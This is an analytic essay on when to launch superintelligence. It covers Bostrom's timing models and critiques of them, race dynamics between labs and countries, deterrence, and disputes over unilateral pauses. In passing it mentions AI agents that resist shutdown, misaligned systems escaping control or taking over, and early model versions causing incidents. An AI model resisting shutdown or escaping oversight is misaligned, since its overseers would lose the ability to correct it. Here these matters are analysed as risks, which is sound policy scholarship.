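Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people copy their minds onto computers. But nobody has extended a human life by nearly that much. If the medicine has only a 10% chance of working, and people otherwise live their usual 40 years, life expectancy after a safe launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit is 77%. Medical research might also succeed without superintelligence. If it had a 30% chance of giving people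 now alive the same 1,400 years, they could expect 448 years without a launch, compared with 1,400 after a safe launch, and the limit would be 68%. Neither change brings the acceptable risk down to a level most people would call low.

The limit is so high mainly because the only alternative is never to launch. A dying patient should accept terrible odds if her surgeon will operate only today, but not if she can have a safer operation next year.

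### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows waiting. People die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. It makes sense to wait as long as another year reduces the risk by more than it costs in lives. Solving the model for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

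P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

The risk falls at a rate k, which is about 0.105 when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. P* is then 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to 19%, and one that starts at 20% takes about eight months. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
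| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point. During that year 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have survived a launch. More people therefore die because of the delay than are saved by it, so in the model it is better to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

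The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. One death a year for every 40 people would be about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion, but the actual number is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. Most people now alive are not close to death, though their yearly risk will rise as they age.

The death rate matters a lot for short waits. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, so a year's delay removes 2 points of risk. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year offset the gain by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points, which is why he finds that waiting stops being worthwhile within months. At the actual rate, they offset it by only about 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.6 points at first, so the best wait would be several years.

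### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes how much future years are worth. The table shows the effect on the best launch date when the risk starts at 50%. Each row after the first keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the model assumes | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
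| Every year of life counts equally | Now | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | Never | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | Now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Much of the case for accepting an enormous risk therefore depends on valuing life in the distant future nearly as much as life now.

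A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Once the future is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best date, because that date then depends mainly on the chance of reaching that future. If life after launch would be much better than life before it, discounting also starts to favour speed, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the good years to begin.

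Few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, so Bostrom makes each extra year worth less to someone who already has many. These diminishing returns make the model's launch date more cautious, but still not very cautious. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in his model is when it reaches 20.6%. If safety research halves the risk every year, the best time is when it reaches 4.2%, which suggests that speeding up that research is worth more than choosing the perfect date.

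### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

These models assume AGI can be launched at any time, but nobody can build it yet. The later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore separate the years before AGI is possible from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, since researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

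In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause before deployment is 9.4 months. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the fastest research is over.

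Bostrom also asks what to do if developers could speed up the first stage. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to skip all five years, build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should approach AGI quickly and then deploy it carefully.

Under these assumptions, skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from about 20% to about 26%. In the model, this is worthwhile because 12% of people would otherwise die during those years. But at the actual death rate, only about 4% would die, so using the five years would be better if deaths are all that count. The conclusion about pausing before deployment is more robust than the one about hurrying toward AGI.

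The plan also depends on three assumptions about developers and their systems.

- There really is a burst of safety progress. Agents have helped with alignment failures that tests can measure, but have done poorly at open-ended research, so the size of the burst is a guess.
- The danger begins at launch. But early versions of Mythos Preview caused serious incidents before its release.
- Somebody stops. A developer who hurries to AGI and then deploys it immediately gets the speed without the pause that was supposed to justify it.

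In a further version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it as they work. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. In the scenario with five years to AGI, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect deployment.

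If doctors could slow ageing, with specialised AI or without AI, people could also reasonably wait much longer for a safe superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years might then carry no more risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This is a good reason to develop medical AI quickly even while holding back more general agents.

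### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's model supports a pause, but he doesn't conclude that governments should impose one. He lists many ways a real pause could do harm. It might come too early, achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to pause when it would help. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where outsiders would know less about it. A pause could also cause a recession, or lead governments to build a surveillance system that outlasts the danger.

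Bostrom considers it safest for a developer with a clear lead to use some of that lead to take precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer but would be harder to end, and a strict international ban would be harder still. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they apply less to a short delay with a fixed end than to an open-ended ban. Bostrom also doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

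### Counting future generations

The strongest criticism of the paper is that it counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this strange because much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström thinks that isn't enough. He worries that policymakers will take the results as advice, and that Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

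Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that every year of delay in settling space loses a vast number of possible happy lives, but extinction loses all of them. If civilisation could last for a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a ten-million-year delay. Someone who gives future people equal weight should therefore care almost entirely about safety.

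The two papers differ greatly on how much risk a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile. At the death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model, it must remove up to 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, it must remove only about one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Anyone who gives future generations even a small fraction of the weight of present ones will favour longer delays than the 2026 model supports, even if they don't accept the figure in *Astronomical Waste*.

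A shorter argument, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, holds that a five-year pause can be right even if the risk of disaster is only 5%, despite the preventable deaths in the meantime. About 310 million people die in five years, which is 3.8% of the world's population. If only people now alive count, the pause would have to remove about three quarters of a 5% risk to make up for those deaths, which is a lot to expect. A much smaller reduction is enough if future generations count as well.

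### What people want and what they have agreed to

Bostrom's model also assumes that people want very long lives and would take large risks to get them. Häggström thinks an ordinary person would find such a trade bizarre, and would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Bostrom considers the view that 70 years is a full life and that living longer adds little. He replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that young, healthy people would risk several decades of life to gain several centuries.

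People of different ages have different interests in when to launch. Suppose a woman of 80 has 8 years left, a man of 20 has 60 years left, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the formula for P*, she should accept a risk of up to 54%, so she should favor launching immediately. He should wait until the risk falls to 13%, which takes nearly 13 years. Bostrom notes that poor and sick people also have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that prioritizes the worst off would favor an earlier launch. He adds that old people care about their grandchildren and young people about their grandparents, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. But people also care about descendants who haven't been born, which the model leaves out.

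The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Requiring each person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes requiring the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Bostrom could answer that governments also impose risks on people by delaying a cure, and that nobody consents to dying of old age. Both points are true, but doctors still may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if they expect her to benefit. Bostrom himself cautions that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, which leaves open who should decide.

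### Economic growth and total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with Philip Trammell, that faster economic growth can make civilisation safer over its whole future even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

There are two arguments that faster technological progress could reduce the total risk of extinction. The first is that it shortens the dangerous period. Suppose people can build weapons that could end civilisation but can't yet defend against them, creating a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. If good defences take 100 years to develop, the total risk is 18%. If faster progress reduces this to 50 years, the total risk is under 10%. The second is that people buy more safety as they get richer. A second car matters less than a first, but staying alive matters at least as much as before, so a rich society is willing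 to give up more consumption to reduce the risk. On this view, risk first rises with technology and then falls, and growth brings the safer period closer.

This argument applies to dangers that depend on how long people spend at a given stage, but not to dangers that come from the transition itself. If civilisation has to get through ten risky inventions, each with a 2% chance of disaster, the total risk is 18% whether this takes ten years or a hundred. If haste raises the chance to 3% for each invention, the total is 26%. The launch of a misaligned superintelligence is a danger of the second kind, so faster AI development reduces total risk only if it prevents enough other disasters to compensate. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also recognise that the result can fail if policy is bad enough, for example if a society gets richer but doesn't spend the money on safety.

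In Damon Binder's 2021 model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this rule gives a wait of about 29 years. For the same AI risk, Bostrom's model of existing people gives eight months, because in that model every ordinary death is a reason to launch sooner.

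Charles Jones takes a different approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep the wealth they have gained. The best moment to stop is when:

Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Jones starts with a value of 6, meaning that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. How fast this value rises depends on how much people enjoy additional wealth. If each doubling of income is equally welcome, the value reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, but they have faced a 33% chance of extinction. If additional wealth loses its appeal somewhat faster, as many economists believe, the value reaches 10 after only four and a half years, with a total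 extinction risk of about 4%.

Wealth alone is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction, at least for people who are already comfortable. But Bostrom notes that Jones finds much more risk acceptable if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. That agrees with Bostrom's results, in which longer life is the main reason to accept risk.

### Effective accelerationism

Some supporters of speed don't try to weigh these risks. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that Guillaume Verdon and others started in 2022. Its founders argue from physics that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that people should help them spread. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the more familiar argument that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of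 murder.

Andreessen bases his argument on markets and the record of past progress. Markets use knowledge spread among millions of people that no regulator could collect, and companies that sell bad products lose customers. Technology has also solved many problems that earlier technology created. These are good reasons to let companies experiment with most products, including many uses of AI.

Market prices are a weaker guide when a mistake could kill people who never bought the product. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 billion from a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. That chance amounts to 82 million expected deaths, but the owners can lose at most their investment and their own lives, so the system's market price will not reflect the harm. The record of progress has a similar limit, because people were able to correct past mistakes by surviving them, and no one would survive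 extinction.

On alignment, Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He thinks it makes no sense to say that AI could decide to kill us, because it has no wants. But Thornley's theorems about resisting shutdown can apply to agents that want nothing in the human sense.

Another answer, from the founders of effective accelerationism, is that intelligence doesn't have to remain human. This resembles the young Yudkowsky's view that humanity's role is to create its successors. This answer avoids the alignment worry by accepting the outcome most people want alignment to prevent. Accepting it also means giving up the promise to save lives, since a person who dies when AI takes over gains nothing from its later success.

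Accelerationists could make a much better argument for growth from Aschenbrenner and Trammell's work. But that argument depends on a richer society choosing to spend more on safety, so it offers little support to people who oppose safety rules.

### Whether a pause might become permanent

A temporary delay would lead to some deaths, while a permanent one would lose everything superintelligence could offer. LessWrong contributor wolajacy argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026) that a pause now would probably become permanent, which would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

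Wolajacy expects a pause in AI development to lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest. If AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, progress depends on better chips and growing investment. Chips improve slowly, as part of general technological progress, while investment depends on confidence. Wolajacy argues that a pause would scare investors away and that it would be hard to persuade them to return.

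Earlier the same month, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, called the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time low. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. She also finds it strange that the present generation trusts itself with the decision so much more than it trusts later ones. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

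The investment argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If investors cut their spending to a tenth and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the reduced budget will buy as much computing as the original did after a little over eight years. Political bans may last longer. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades and show little sign of lifting the bans. But the 1974 halt to some DNA experiments ended the following year, and AI has far more commercial and military value than cloning, so there would be constant pressure to resume.

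A simple calculation shows how likely permanence would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a pause. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but has a chance r of never ending. Ignoring deaths during the pause and the value of life without superintelligence, it is worthwhile if:

(1 − r) × 0.9 > 0.8, which means r < 11%

Even a pause that halves the risk is a mistake if wolajacy is right that a permanent halt is likely, but the possibility of a permanent halt barely matters if Grace is right. Neither estimates how likely a permanent halt is, and the likelihood would depend heavily on the kind of pause.

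Anthropic announced a much smaller delay on the day wolajacy's post appeared. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it strengthened its safeguards. Smaller internal experiments continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

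About 7 million people, or 0.09% of the world's population, die every six weeks. Even if a six-week delay postponed every future cure by six weeks, and those cures would have saved everyone who died in that time, the delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. A delay this short is also unlikely to drive investors away permanently.

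Whether a ban is effectively permanent for someone depends on their age. Grace's reply is strong from the point of view of civilisation, in whose history a 60-year ban would be a brief interruption. But the same ban would be permanent for a woman of 80 who hopes that AI will cure her, because she would die before it ended.

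## Whether competition makes speed the safer choice

Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient treats humanity as one person deciding when to have an operation, but several companies and at least two governments can each decide to go ahead. A developer who waits can't make the others wait. Many people conclude that someone will build superintelligent agents anyway, and that it is therefore safer for the more careful company or the more democratic country to do it first. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online post, lists the usual reasons for calling superintelligence inevitable: capitalism, a lack of regulation, China, and "Moloch", a nickname for competition that traps everyone in an outcome nobody wants.

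The argument about companies and the argument about countries rest on different premises. Supporters of a careful company expect it to take more precautions than its rivals and to influence laws and the rest of the industry. They don't have to believe that the winner will rule the world. Supporters of a national race usually believe something close to that, since their main fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to dominate everyone else.

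Fear of a foreign rival is also no reason for two companies in the same country to race each other. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. The American government could pass a single law delaying all American companies by six months, and they would still be ahead. No authority has similar power over both the United States and China.

Racing may pay for a company's owners even if it makes everyone less safe, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. To see when racing helps the world, suppose a catastrophe is 20% likely if the careful company gets there first and 30% likely if a careless one does. By racing, the careful company raises its chance of being first from 20% to 50%:

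Without racing: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 28%

With racing: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%

Racing lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. But if rivals respond by testing less, and this adds 5 points whoever wins, the total risk is 30%, which is 2 points higher than if the company had not raced.

### How a race wears down precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model has four steps:

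1. Each team has some ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.1, even the least able team can beat a fully careful one by taking no precautions.

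A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

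s × e / µ = 1 / n, which means s = µ / (e × n)

With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the risk is 80%. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases with µ = 1.

| What teams know about ability | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
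|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own ability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

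Knowledge is dangerous because teams that have it can tell when they need to cut corners. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, that is only 20%. If the leader took more precautions, the second team could gain by cutting its own and overtaking. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to knowing nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now compare their models on public tests within days of a release, which brings them closer to knowing each other's ability.

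The link between lead and safety supports part of the case for racing, because a careful developer that is far ahead can take the time to be careful. However, the teams in the model all have the same values, so the results don't directly show what happens when one team cares more about safety than the others. Suppose we extend the model by adding a third team to two that have an enmity of 1 and know nothing about any team's ability. If the newcomer behaves like them, all three cut their safety to 1/3 and the risk rises from 50% to 67%. If it insists on complete safety and the others stay at 1/2, the risk falls only to 48%, because the newcomer wins just one race in 24. A careful company that enters a race therefore faces strong pressure to stop being careful.

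This pressure depends on µ, which nobody has measured for AI. If skill counted for twice as much, two teams in the top row would take full precautions even at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research toward methods where teams gain little by cutting corners, and encouraging teams to merge or share their discoveries.

### The assumptions behind a national race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the claim that a country, usually the United States, should try above all to build AGI before anyone else. AGI here means an agent at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Supporters of a race make four assumptions:

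- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- National security and prosperity depend heavily on which country gains that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing or probably will.

American politicians and companies had made these ideas familiar before 2026. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the country set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory imperative.

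Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on whether racing serves a country's own interests. A country could have a selfish reason to race even if its victory were no better for anyone else, but a moral case for racing would also have to show that its victory is much better for the world, including people in other countries. An American might think this is true of a US victory because he expects a democracy to use its power less harshly than a dictatorship would.

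They compare the options using a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the countries. The top row represents the view of people who favour racing, and each later row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the country takes into account | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
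| The four assumptions | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

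Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order is enough to show that the dangers of a race don't by themselves give either country a reason to stop. In the second row, racing is still better than losing, so both countries race and end up with 1.

This changes if a race is worse than losing. Suppose a race will probably end with neither country in control of its agents and is therefore worth −1, while losing to the rival is still worth 0. A country should then hold back even if it is sure its rival will race. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether domination by a rival is worse than a high risk of extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse but leave this out of their numbers, and take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race.

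### What a race adds to the danger

Solving alignment would directly remove only one of the dangers they have in mind, the danger from misaligned agents. A small group in control of aligned AGI could still use it to seize power, and a country that expects to lose the race might start a war while it can. Rapid changes could also overwhelm institutions one after another, or competition could lead people to hand over decisions to AI until nobody is really in charge.

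Nuclear war is a particular worry. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could still strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find a rival's submarines and missiles, that country might be able to destroy them in a first strike. If the rival believed this, even wrongly, it might keep its weapons ready to launch at the first ambiguous sign of an attack. A race also leaves diplomats less time to agree on limits and encourages secrecy about the systems they would need to discuss.

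Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer that refuses to fall behind won't act on a bad result.

### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching AGI first would decide the race. If capability rises in many small steps, the leader might dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one that is a single step behind. Turning better AI into military power also takes factories and large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

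A large lead may also be hard to keep. Rivals can copy a leader's methods, train their own models on the answers its models give, or steal the models themselves. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3, but only level 5 would reliably keep out the best-resourced state hackers. A country that races with weak security may therefore speed up its rival as well. And a rival that expects to be dominated has a strong incentive to sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres.

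The best argument that a small lead could give a country a decisive advantage is that AI will soon improve itself. Suppose a country is three months ahead when its agents make research ten times faster. In the next three months it could make two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival reaches the point where the leader started.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but point out that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its agents. The faster those agents improve, the less time anyone has to check them. Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A one-in-four chance that the winner would lose control and end up with nothing would reduce the value by the same amount.

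When racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends heavily on the last change, the benefits of cooperation.

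### Deterrence and cooperation

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries. They called this mutually assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The means would include covert sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles.

Deterrence might buy time for safety research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aren't sure it is wise. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do more with less equipment, so there may be no large target left to attack. If projects become good at defending themselves against sabotage and hackers, missiles will be the only way left to stop them, and a government might fire them at a data centre on a mistaken suspicion. Deterrence also works only if every government involved understands the threat and believes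 it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have more confidence in cooperation. Countries could agree on safety tests, jointly study ways to prevent misuse, or hold off on AGI altogether. Inspectors could check compliance, partly by monitoring the large groups of chips that frontier training still requires, and sanctions could deter cheating. The Cold War showed that hostile countries can reach such agreements. Because cooperation could bring these benefits in addition to avoiding a race, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

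The result is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but a hunter who waits alone gets nothing, so each may settle for a hare. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q). Restraint is better when:

5q > 1 + 2q, which means q > 1/3

Either country's behaviour can change q. A government that starts a crash programme gives its rival a reason to start one too, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries weren't yet racing, because governments invested relatively little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models. They also cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found little evidence that China was pursuing such a race. These observations are more than a year old, and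 they concern countries rather than companies, which do compete.

### The reply from those who would race

Supporters of racing can answer that a country can't let its survival depend on a rival's good intentions. The one-third threshold is based on valuing a loss at 0. If domination by the rival is valued at −10 instead, restraint is better only when q is above 85%. A government that can't see inside its rival's laboratories may never be that confident.

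Inspection could provide the confidence, but how good it has to be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose restraint is worth 3 to each side and a secret project is worth 4 if it succeeds. If inspectors discover it, both countries race and get 1. With d as the chance of discovery, cheating doesn't pay if:

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d < 3, which means d > 1/3

But if success brings world domination worth 20, the chance of discovery has to be above 89%. People who believe most strongly in a decisive strategic advantage therefore have the best reason to distrust an agreement. They would also gain the most from one that worked, since they expect losing to be terrible.

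Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that inspections can reveal secrets, that more efficient training will make secret projects easier to hide, and that few people have made concrete proposals for enforcement. They don't estimate how likely an agreement is. Their argument is strongest against a country that races without trying to negotiate, and weaker against one that has tried and failed and can see its rival speeding up. That country would still have to ask whether racing is likely to end in control or catastrophe.

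### How the argument was used in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy, dropping its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the original policy had generally consisted of unilateral commitments.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, argued in September that "you can't do safety from second place." The podcast host Shapira discussed the claim with the safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). The claim is too strong as applied to research, since Anthropic's own August study tested its alignment methods on small open models, which a company in second place could do just as well. It is more plausible as applied to influence, because governments and rivals may listen more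 to a company with leading models.

A leader that asks everyone to slow down understandably invites suspicion, because a pause that freezes everyone in place benefits whoever is ahead. In June, Anthropic called on the main laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development because AI might soon design its own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The paper is a Chinese academic response, not the government's position. In the stag hunt, suspicion about the leader's motives lowers the rival's estimate of q, so even a sincere offer may fail unless the rival can verify it.

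### The dispute over pausing alone

A participant in the 2023 debate *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that a pause by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances, probably won't stop the race, and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers.

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander defines it as the view that companies, employees and countries that take alignment seriously must stop work on advanced AI whatever others do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

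Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect Plan C. In Plan C, the careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, work on making it safe, and release it only when a careless company is about to overtake them. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks stopping unilaterally would sacrifice much of Plan C to make Plan A more likely.

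Some invented numbers show when he would be right. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. Suppose also that if careful companies stop alone, the chance of a pause doubles to 20%, but the chance of survival without one falls by a sixth.

| Survival without a worldwide pause | Overall survival if careful companies continue | Overall survival if they stop |
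|---|---|---|
| 60%, or 50% without the careful companies | 64% | 59% |
| 18%, or 15% without the careful companies | 26% | 31% |

Whether someone should want the careful companies to continue depends on how likely they think Plan C is to succeed and how much those companies' presence helps. A participant in an earlier online exchange, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, called a lone pause irreversible and very unlikely to spread. Another replied that it was implausible that Anthropic would solve alignment in time but whoever overtook it would not. If alignment needs only a sufficiently capable AI to work on it, the new leader could use one too. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, having the most careful company in front won't help. A careful company makes a difference only between these extremes, where extra care is enough to succeed.

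Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks people who quit the labs and raise the alarm are clearly having an effect. He also thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they first appear.

A company can pause alone without promising to stay paused. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. This avoids most of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its researchers and income and can rejoin the race. It would lose some of its lead but learn whether its rivals were willing to stop. Irving admits that this plan is harder to carry out than it sounds. For example, if a rival announces a pause but keeps buying chips, managers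 have to decide whether it has really paused, and he says companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He finds Alexander's tone much more thoughtful than that of people who openly want America to dominate. But he thinks both plans amount to saying that "we are the good guys", so we should build powerful AI before the bad guys do. The objection has force because each competitor can reason this way about itself. If three companies each think they are the most careful, all three will speed up, and at least two of them will be wrong.

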